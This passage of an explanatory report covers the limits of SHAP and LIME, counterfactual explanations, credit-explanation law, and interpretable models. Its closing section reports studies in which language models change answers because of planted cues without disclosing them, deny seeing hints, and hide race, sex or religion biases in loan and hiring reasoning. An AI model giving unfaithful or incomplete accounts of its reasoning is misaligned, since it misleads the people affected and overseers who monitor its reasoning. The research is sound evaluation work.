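In all these cases, the developer can check the lead against other evidence, and a false lead does little harm. Günther, Szabados and colleagues are sceptical of such explanations in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), but accept them for exploring data and finding bugs. The methods are also more dependable on simple models. *XAI-Units* (2025) tested them on models built to behave in known ways. All of them did well on the simplest type, but LIME and a version of SHAP tended to do worse on highly non-linear models.

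### Cause and discrimination

A high score means that an input influenced the model, not that it causes the outcome. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a 2026 review of heart damage from cancer drugs, notes that SHAP does not explain why a particular patient developed that damage. A medicine might score highly because doctors prescribe it to people who are already ill, but stopping it would not make those people healthier.

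Input scores also cannot show that a system does not discriminate. Suppose a bank's model uses only postcode, and gives 80 points to applicants in one area and 40 to those in the other. If 80% of group B but only 20% of group A live in the low-scoring area, the average score is 72 for group A and 48 for group B.

An analyst uses SHAP to explain the score of a group B applicant from the low-scoring area, and includes group membership in the calculation. The usual version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs with values from anyone in the baseline. It gives postcode −20 and group 0, because the model never uses group. Another version takes those values only from people who share the applicant's known inputs. Knowing that someone belongs to group B then lowers the expected score from 60 to 48, so this version gives postcode −14 and group −6.

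The zero and the −6 come from the same model, and the groups' averages differ by 24 points whichever score is reported. Yet the zero can look like proof that the model does not discriminate, and the −6 like proof that it uses group membership. The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness did not use race either, so the usual version of the scoring method would have given race a score of zero. To find such gaps, an auditor has to compare outcomes between groups.

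A vendor can also build a discriminatory model to look innocent under these methods.

### Why the scores do not say what to change

People naturally read a positive score as a reason to have more of something. Suppose a model scores people by their number of credit cards:

| Cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

If the baseline consists of equal numbers of people with no cards, one card and two cards, the average score is 40. An applicant with four cards scores 70, so SHAP assigns the cards +30. But adding a fifth card would lower the applicant's score by 10 points, and cancelling one of the four would raise it by 10.

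*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. Second, if the model adds together a separate contribution from each input, an input's score must depend only on that input's contribution.

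The theorem limits how reliably someone can use the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output. The worst-case chance of being right when the output would rise, plus the worst-case chance of being right when it would fall, cannot exceed 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves. This limit applies to any class of models flexible enough to bend in a few places, including ordinary neural networks.

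The proof works by changing the model's scores for inputs far from the applicant's. In the example, if the scores for three, four and five cards stay the same and the others rise until the baseline average is 70, the cards get 0 instead of +30. If the average rises to 90, they get −20. In every version, a fifth card lowers the applicant's score by 10 points. A model in which a fifth card raises the applicant's score can also give the cards +30, so the number given to the cards is not enough to tell good advice from bad.

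A worst-case theorem does not show how often the methods fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, probably because they measure only how the model behaves near the applicant's inputs, but no method beat guessing on images.

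Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In one of their examples with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

### Later theorems

Günther and colleagues propose a less demanding test. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that the decision alone does not. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and collecting more explanations does not help. It passes when the depth has a known limit. Every real tree has a limit, but the person who receives the explanation rarely knows it, so Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such facts along with the scores. The test counts only patterns that an explanation rules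 out with certainty, so an explanation that fails might still make some patterns less likely.

Correlated inputs such as income and rent are hard to rank even in simple models, because two equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can then reflect each model faithfully, stay the same across equally accurate models and put every pair of inputs in order. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by ranking income and rent as tied. Similarly, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of correlated inputs together. This makes sense for income and rent, but an auditor who groups income with postcode can no longer see whether the model relies on postcode, which reveals ethnicity.

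### When methods disagree

LIME measures the model's slope near the applicant, while SHAP measures the distance from a baseline. In the credit card example, LIME would show that each extra card subtracts 10 points and SHAP would give the cards +30, and both results would be correct.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One had two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method,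 or did not know how to choose.

In case studies that included German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP still sometimes disagreed on whether an input pushed a prediction up or down. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that even one method, SHAP, can score inputs differently for models of different types that make the same predictions. A vendor's update to a new type of model could therefore change the stated reasons for a refusal without changing any decisions.

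Agreement between methods gives an applicant some reassurance, but only a little when the methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which both did little better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests.

### Whether explanations protect users from a bad model

A correct explanation helps only if the reader notices what is wrong and acts on it. A 2023 randomised study in JAMA tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant was to assess two cases alone, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

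One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with no model | 73.0% | – |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
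| Change with a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost, a gain that was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a 2.7-point drop to a 7.2-point gain, so even the best case would not have recovered all the lost accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so training might help. The researchers also suggested that written explanations might work better than images.

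Later research gives little reason to expect more from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not significant. Because the surgeons saw the heatmap last, some of that increase may have come from looking at the scan again. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

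Some studies find a benefit. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians were more accurate with explanations, but the system's advice was always correct, so anything that made them more likely to follow it, including blind trust, would have raised their accuracy. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, cites a system that combined SHAP scores with a measure of the model's uncertainty and cut mismatched antibiotic choices by up to half for three kinds of bacteria. Because the system used both, it is hard to say which helped.

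Explanations could plausibly lead to misplaced trust, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians went along with the system 86% of the time on average, and the researchers concluded that they relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. But the wrong predictions seem to have come in the hardest cases, where people rely on advice anyway, so the explanations may not have caused the overreliance. Explanations also don't reliably increase trust. The antimicrobial review cites an earlier review in which they increased it in only half of the studies. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) makes the more important point that trust should match how reliable the system is. A study can test whether explanations help with this only if it includes wrong advice and compares people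 who see an explanation with people who do not, as the JAMA study did.

### Official toolkits that recommend LIME and SHAP

Governments have nevertheless promoted these methods. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, reviewed more than 30 official guides, questionnaires and software packages for managing AI risks, from 13 national jurisdictions. Six of the national governments' tools mentioned SHAP or LIME, and a further 12 items in a catalogue run by an international organisation recommended one or both.

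Kaye and Dixon object that officials present the methods as ways to explain complex models, although researchers have found them unreliable for that purpose. They also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not say accurately what the scores meant. Some trusted the tools because they were popular, and an official recommendation is likely to strengthen that trust.

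The review found that more than 38% of the tools mention, recommend or include a problematic measure, but this figure covers three measures, not only SHAP and LIME. A mention may also come with a warning, and the review did not measure how often agencies relied on misleading explanations. Still, Kaye and Dixon reasonably ask that toolkits state what each method is suitable for and how it has been tested.

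### When input scores are enough

Input scores are adequate when the suspected problem is faulty data or an unusual input, and someone can confirm and fix it. A deployer can often confirm the problem with LIME or SHAP, but usually needs the vendor to retrain the model to fix it. If the scores suggest that postcode matters too much, the deployer can take 1,000 past applicants, give each 50 other postcodes and count how many decisions change. This takes 50,000 model runs, which is practical for most credit models if the vendor allows it.

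Input scores are not enough to tell someone how to get a different decision, even where the law requires reasons. They are also a weak safeguard when busy professionals are expected to catch the model's mistakes. The deployer should first test whether those professionals notice deliberately wrong advice.

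## Reasons people can use: counterfactuals, legal notices and interpretable models

An applicant rejected by a bank may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out these three aims in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and argued that a bank can serve all of them without explaining how its model works internally. Input scores such as SHAP's can help the applicant understand the decision, but they are a poor guide to what to change. For that, the applicant needs to know what would have led to approval.

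### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation states such a change. In Wachter and colleagues' example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. To find a statement like this, software searches for an altered version of the applicant's record that gets the desired score and differs as little as possible from the real one. It minimises this quantity:

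λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real record, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record and y′ is the desired score. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the record has changed. The software raises λ, the weight of the penalty for missing the desired score, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 56 on this invented formula:

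score = 20 + income in £1,000s + 3 × years in current job − 6 × payments missed in the past year

An applicant earns £30,000, has been in the same job for two years and has missed two payments. The score is 44, so the applicant needs 12 more points.

Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation so that a change in income can be compared with a change in years. Half of all people are within this distance of the median. Suppose the deviation is £10,000 for income, two years for time in a job and one for the number of missed payments.

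| Change | New score | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income rises from £30,000 to £42,000 | 56 | 12/10 = 1.2 |
| Time in job rises from two years to six | 56 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Missed payments fall from two to none | 56 | 2/1 = 2 |

The change in income is the smallest, so the bank would tell the applicant that an income of £42,000 would have been enough. If λ were 0.01, the search would stop at £37,000 and a score of 51. If λ were 1, the search would get within £50 of the right answer. Adding up distances in this way tends to put the whole change into one or two inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

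### Several answers, some of them impossible

All three rows of the table are true, and their order depends on how the bank measures distance. If the median absolute deviation of income were £5,000, the change in income would have a distance of 2.4 and come last. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

A bank that offers only one counterfactual may hide a mistake. Suppose an application was marked down for two missed payments that belong to somebody else with the same name. If the counterfactual mentions only income, the applicant will never find out. A counterfactual is therefore a weak basis for contesting a decision unless the applicant can also see the data. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and to give them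 a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

Some counterfactuals require changes that people cannot make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. With a crude distance measure, one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4. A better measure left earlier grades unchanged, but for both Black students among the five examples it combined a higher exam score with a change of race to white. Students cannot change their race, but the result is evidence that race affected the prediction and could support a legal challenge. A counterfactual that leaves race out does not show that race had no effect, because the search looks only for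 the nearest change.

The method also treats inputs as if each could change alone. The applicant in the example might reach £42,000 by moving to a new employer, but their time in the job would then drop to zero, giving a score of 50 and another refusal. They would need £48,000 to be approved after the move. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because a model of how the inputs affect one another is hard to build and harder to explain. They also point out that it suits a search for errors in a record, since correcting one entry does not change the others.

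### Advice that people can follow

Recourse means being able to get a different decision through actions within one's reach. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of someone who cannot become younger but could cancel some credit cards. In 2019 the computer scientists Ustun, Spangher and Liu published a method that searches only among such actions:

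minimise cost(a), where f(x + a) is at least the pass mark and a belongs to A(x)

Here a is an action, and A(x) is the set of actions open to this person. The developer holds race constant, lets time in a job increase only as time passes, and limits how far income can rise. With a simple formula like the bank's, software can also prove that no permitted action would lead to approval. The applicant then knows not to waste effort, and the bank can count how many people it leaves with no way to qualify.

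Suppose the applicant's present employer would raise their pay by £3,000 at most. This rules out the £42,000 answer, but the applicant could still qualify by waiting a year without missing a payment. By then, their earlier missed payments would no longer count, they would have been in the job for three years, and their score would be 59 without a pay rise. The original search would have ranked this option last, with a distance of 2.5.

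Later methods, including one that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed in 2021, add a causal model, so that changing employers resets the time in the job. This gives more realistic advice if the causal model is right, but someone has to supply that model.

Advice that was correct when the bank gave it can stop working if the model changes. If defaults rise during the year and the bank raises its pass mark to 60, the applicant who waited will be refused again with 59. Recommending the smallest change makes this especially likely because it takes the applicant exactly to the pass mark. Developers can search for changes that would work under a range of slightly different models, as Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed in 2021, but the applicant then has to do more. The bank could instead promise to apply the old rule to anyone who follows its advice by a certain date, which would put the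 risk on the bank, since it decides when to update the model.

A bank also has reason to be careful about which actions it recommends. Paying bills on time probably makes someone a safer borrower, but cancelling a credit card to raise their score may not. If many applicants cancel cards for this reason, the number of cards will predict repayment less well, and the bank will have to change its scoring formula.

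### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but they don't have to advise applicants. Under Regulation B, they have 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires them to state the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

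The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the system scored, even if an applicant would not see how a factor such as "age of automobile" relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

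A lender may pick the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The two methods can produce different notices. With invented averages, the applicant who scored 44 would fall short by these amounts:

| | Applicant's points | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
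| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 45 | 15 |
| Time in job | 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Missed payments | −12 | −4 | 8 | −6 | 6 |

The first method gives missed payments as the main reason and the second gives income, and both notices would comply. When a model's formula only adds up points, SHAP gives the same shortfalls if it uses the same comparison group, so a lender could reasonably use it to choose the reasons. When a model's inputs interact, the lender would have to show that SHAP's results are substantially similar to those of an accepted method.

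In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they had to give the reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complicated for them to identify those reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025. Further guidance from the CFPB (2023), since archived, warned lenders not to tick a reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. Lenders must still disclose the actual reasons, because that requirement is in the regulation and its commentary.

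### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law requires more. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her credit too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this decision was unsure what the firm should hand over, so it asked the EU's highest court.

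On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to say how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals in 2017 partly because they thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court has now recognised that right and suggested something close to their method.

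A firm also cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. But SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that in the 2023 SCHUFA case the same Court treated a credit agency's score as itself a decision where the lender gives it a determining role. A lender therefore can't always avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the result.

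For loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further, applying whenever a credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and have a person review the decision. *Consumer Credit Directive 2.0* (Huertas, 2024) gives 20 November 2026 as the date these rules take full effect.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the decision-making procedure. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to such an explanation, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring.

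Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the 2026 amendment delayed the main rules for systems of this kind from that date to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III as delayed, and Article 86 is in another chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns against assuming a blanket postponement. However, the delayed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right until December 2027, and a court may have to settle that.

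### Which method meets which duty

| Legal duty | Suitable method | What the method leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US credit notice | Points from a simple formula, or input scores with a suitable comparison group | What the applicant should change |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | A plain account of the data and procedure, plus counterfactuals | Whether the rule itself is fair |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The same, with the risks and effects of the automated processing | The review by a person |
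| AI Act, Article 86 | The main reasons, plus a record of how staff used the output | How much staff relied on the output, if nobody recorded it |
| Colorado law | A copy of the data used | How the system used the data |

Górski thinks technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper and the consumer learns nothing useful. He would read the right to an explanation as including the legal reasons why the decision was acceptable. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, allows lenders to use only relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate. A lender that considers the age of an applicant's car would have to justify that choice as well as disclose it.

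A justification would help people whose data is correct but who object to the rule. But a lawyer can write a good justification for almost any refusal afterwards, whether or not it describes what produced the score. It is therefore safer to give a justification alongside the actual reasons than instead of them.

### Models that people can read

The bank in the example can easily find the actual reasons because its formula is a scorecard, which gives points for each fact and adds them up. Lenders have used scorecards for decades. Anyone with the table of points can check a score by hand, and the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation.

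Scorecards can miss patterns that are not straight lines. An explainable boosting machine keeps the addition but lets each input have its own curve:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(time in job) + f₃(missed payments) + f₁₂(income, time in job)

Training starts with a flat curve for each input and adjusts the curves slightly, one at a time, cycling through all the inputs thousands of times. It then adds a few terms for pairs of inputs that matter in combination. The developer can plot each curve and read an applicant's points from it. In the earlier credit card example, the curve would rise up to three cards and fall after that, so an applicant with four could see that a fifth would lower their score. SHAP's +30 for the same applicant did not show this. With hundreds of inputs, though, few people would look at every plot.

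Reading the curves can expose errors that accuracy tests miss. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a model of this type that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had treated them as emergencies, and the intensive care had kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Test data could not reveal the problem because it contained the same pattern, but a doctor who saw the asthma term would know it was wrong, and a developer could remove it.

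The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019. She argued that organisations should stop using black boxes with separate explanations for high-stakes decisions if a readable model would do as well. Her main objection was that these explanations are not fully faithful to the black box. One that agreed with it in every case could replace it, and one that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about one person in ten. She also worried that mistakes in the inputs would go unnoticed. After a parole board turned him down, the New York prisoner Glenn Rodríguez found an error in the answers behind his COMPAS score, but he could not show how much it mattered because the vendor kept the weights secret.

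### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 100 pieces of information.

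Credit data gives a similar result. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain black-box models of loan repayment. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and reported that the methods differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within random sampling error. In 2019 Microsoft researchers who developed software for explainable boosting machines compared these readable models with two leading complex methods on five public datasets. The readable models did at least as well as both complex methods on four datasets, and slightly worse than one of them on the fifth, which covered credit fraud.

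This evidence comes largely from people who build or advocate readable models, and all of it concerns data in tables. It does not extend to photographs or free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone and neural networks have a large advantage. Even for tables, a small loss of accuracy can matter when a model handles many cases. A model that is half a percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more mistakes in 200,000 applications. A deployer can ask the vendor to train both kinds of model for its own case and compare them on the same test cases, as Upstart does with its alternatives. The vendor can then use the size of the difference to justify a black box.

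Vendors have reasons to resist interpretable models, which are easy to copy and can take more expert time to build well. But a vendor's wish to protect its product is not evidence that a black-box model predicts better.

### Who can correct the decision

A readable model can still be biased. For Smart Check, Amsterdam chose a model that people could inspect, but it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Rudin's arrest rules explicitly treat young men differently from young women, and they predict arrests, which depend on where police patrol. The bank's scorecard gives three points for every year in the current job, which disadvantages people who recently took time out to care for children. Anyone can see that rule, but measuring how many people it harms requires comparing selection rates or error rates between groups.

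Readers also don't necessarily use what they can see. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output. But transparency made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

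Correcting a decision also requires someone with the power to change it. The Austrian customer had already won a final decision against Dun & Bradstreet before the case reached the EU's highest court, and she still had no adequate explanation. Even with one, she would have needed the firm to correct any error and the phone company to reconsider. A reviewer at a bank needs access to the original record, the authority to overturn the score and enough time to do it. The bank also has to keep the version of the model that made the decision. Beaudouin and colleagues count creating and storing decision logs among the costs of explanation.

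Giving people reasons for a decision is an adequate response when the harm comes from an error in their record or a circumstance they can change, and the deployer will reopen the case. It does not address a gap between groups, because each applicant sees only their own decision. A deployer can check whether its explanations work by counting how many people challenge a refusal, how many of those challenges succeed and how many applicants who follow its advice get the loan. If hardly any challenges succeed, either the decisions are nearly always right or the reviewers are not reviewing them properly. An independent check of a random sample of refusals would help determine which.

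## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A language model has no table of points, as a scorecard does, but it will give reasons for any answer on request. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An employer that screens CVs with a language model can get a paragraph of reasons for every rejection at little extra cost. Those reasons may be sensible but have little to do with why the model rejected the applicant.

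### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what produced the output. Suppose a model rejects an applicant called Aisha and writes that she lacks management experience, which her CV confirms. If the model accepts the same CV under the name Emily, the missing experience did not decide the outcome, so the explanation is unfaithful even though what it says about Aisha is true.

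A language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by adding one likely word or part of a word after another. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the calculation behind the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* adds that the same prompt can lead to different answers and explanations on different runs. If an employer asks the model to explain a rejection a week later, the explanation is therefore new output, not a record of the earlier decision.

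Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match each way that written reasoning can mislead with a test that can detect it:

| What goes wrong | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write at length to reach the answer, but the words do not describe the calculation | Delete or alter steps, and check whether the answer gets worse |
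| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether the answer gets worse |

### Planting a cue

Researchers have used the cue test more than any other test. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. Then they repeat the question with an added sentence, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the added sentence probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention the professor.

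*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) established the method of adding cues to prompts and checking whether the models' reasoning mentions them. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues included an expert's suggestion and worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

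Those models had no special training in reasoning. Later models learned to write long reasoning before answering, and early tests suggested that this made their explanations more faithful. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful? (2025)*, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of the answers it had switched, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For another kind of cue, both figures were zero.

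In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a larger test by Chen and colleagues that used six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when the cue was not disclosed, so long reasoning is not evidence of disclosure. *Can We Trust AI Explanations? (2026)* reports that some reasoning models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

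Young repeated the test on 12 open models, some of them from early 2026, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs. In 69.7% of those cases the reasoning acknowledged the cue, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate, but the kind of cue mattered a great deal:

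| Cue | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main judge, a language model, counted a cue as acknowledged only if the reasoning depended on it rather than just mentioning it. A second procedure, which began with a search for key phrases, gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor cue. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 74.8% of cues in Young's test but 39% in Anthropic's. Young's cues were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore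 risky, but every study found cases where the reasoning omitted a cue that had changed the answer.

People who use these systems may see only the final answer, which mentions the cue much less often than the reasoning text does. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. If the final answer omits the cue, a caseworker who sees only that answer would have no hint of what had changed it.

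Even when asked afterwards, a model may not disclose what changed its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So (2026)* describes an experiment in which researchers changed models' answers by inserting thoughts into their reasoning, then asked the models to explain those answers. DeepSeek R1 disclosed the inserted thought 35.3% of the time when it was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme.

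*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. The argument has some merit, because a cue might draw a model towards option B while the merits of B that it then writes down also contribute to the answer. The account would then be incomplete rather than invented. But in a decision about a person, an incomplete account can be just as damaging if the omitted factor is their race.

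### What developers disclose about their newest models

Little comparable evidence exists for the strongest models of late 2026. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October and found that none had reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's internal audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind's safety reports did not cover faithfulness systematically.

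A newer difficulty is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. The text such a model writes could be accurate and still omit most of what led to the answer.

### When the hidden influence is race or sex

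Experimenters planted the professor, but in hiring and lending the influences that matter are already in the application. The hiring experiments that added company details to the prompt had found gaps by race and sex that did not appear in the models' stated reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such unstated biases.

The software reads a sample of applications and proposes features that might affect the decision, such as sex, religion or a formal tone. For each feature, it creates two versions of an application that differ only in that feature and asks the model to decide on both. It reports a hidden bias if the feature shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cites the feature in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

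In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved one and rejected the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but in its reasoning for the approval, it treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

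A reviewer who saw only one of the two applications would have accepted the reason given for it, so the bias was visible only when the two were compared.

The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had a hidden bias towards women and five towards people with Black-sounding names. Most of these biases were 3 to 5 points. Every hidden bias by sex favoured women, and every one by race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In loan decisions, two models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 points more often without citing the tone, which could disadvantage groups whose members write less formally.

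These results probably understate the problem, because the software drops any feature that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the changed pairs, even if the reasoning omits it in most of them. The researchers also caution that changing a name may alter more than race or sex, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias. When they deliberately hid biases in one model, the software found 85% of them.

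Even when a model mentions race, it may not be describing how it used race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models. In loan cases it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which counted as a mention. Only the paired test could establish whether race really was irrelevant to its decisions.

The wording of a model's explanations can also be biased. In *Before a Human Reads the Name (2026)*, five models wrote hiring rationales for matched CVs. The rationales for female versions contained a larger share of warmth words and a smaller share of agency words, by roughly 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The word "strong" made up about two-thirds of the agency words. A recruiter who reads the rationales instead of the CVs would get slightly different impressions of otherwise identical candidates.

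### Whether the reasons predict other decisions

All these tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured instead how much a reader can learn from an explanation. They gave a model a case, for example a patient who may have heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. Another model then predicted what the first would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of mistakes that the explanation removes:

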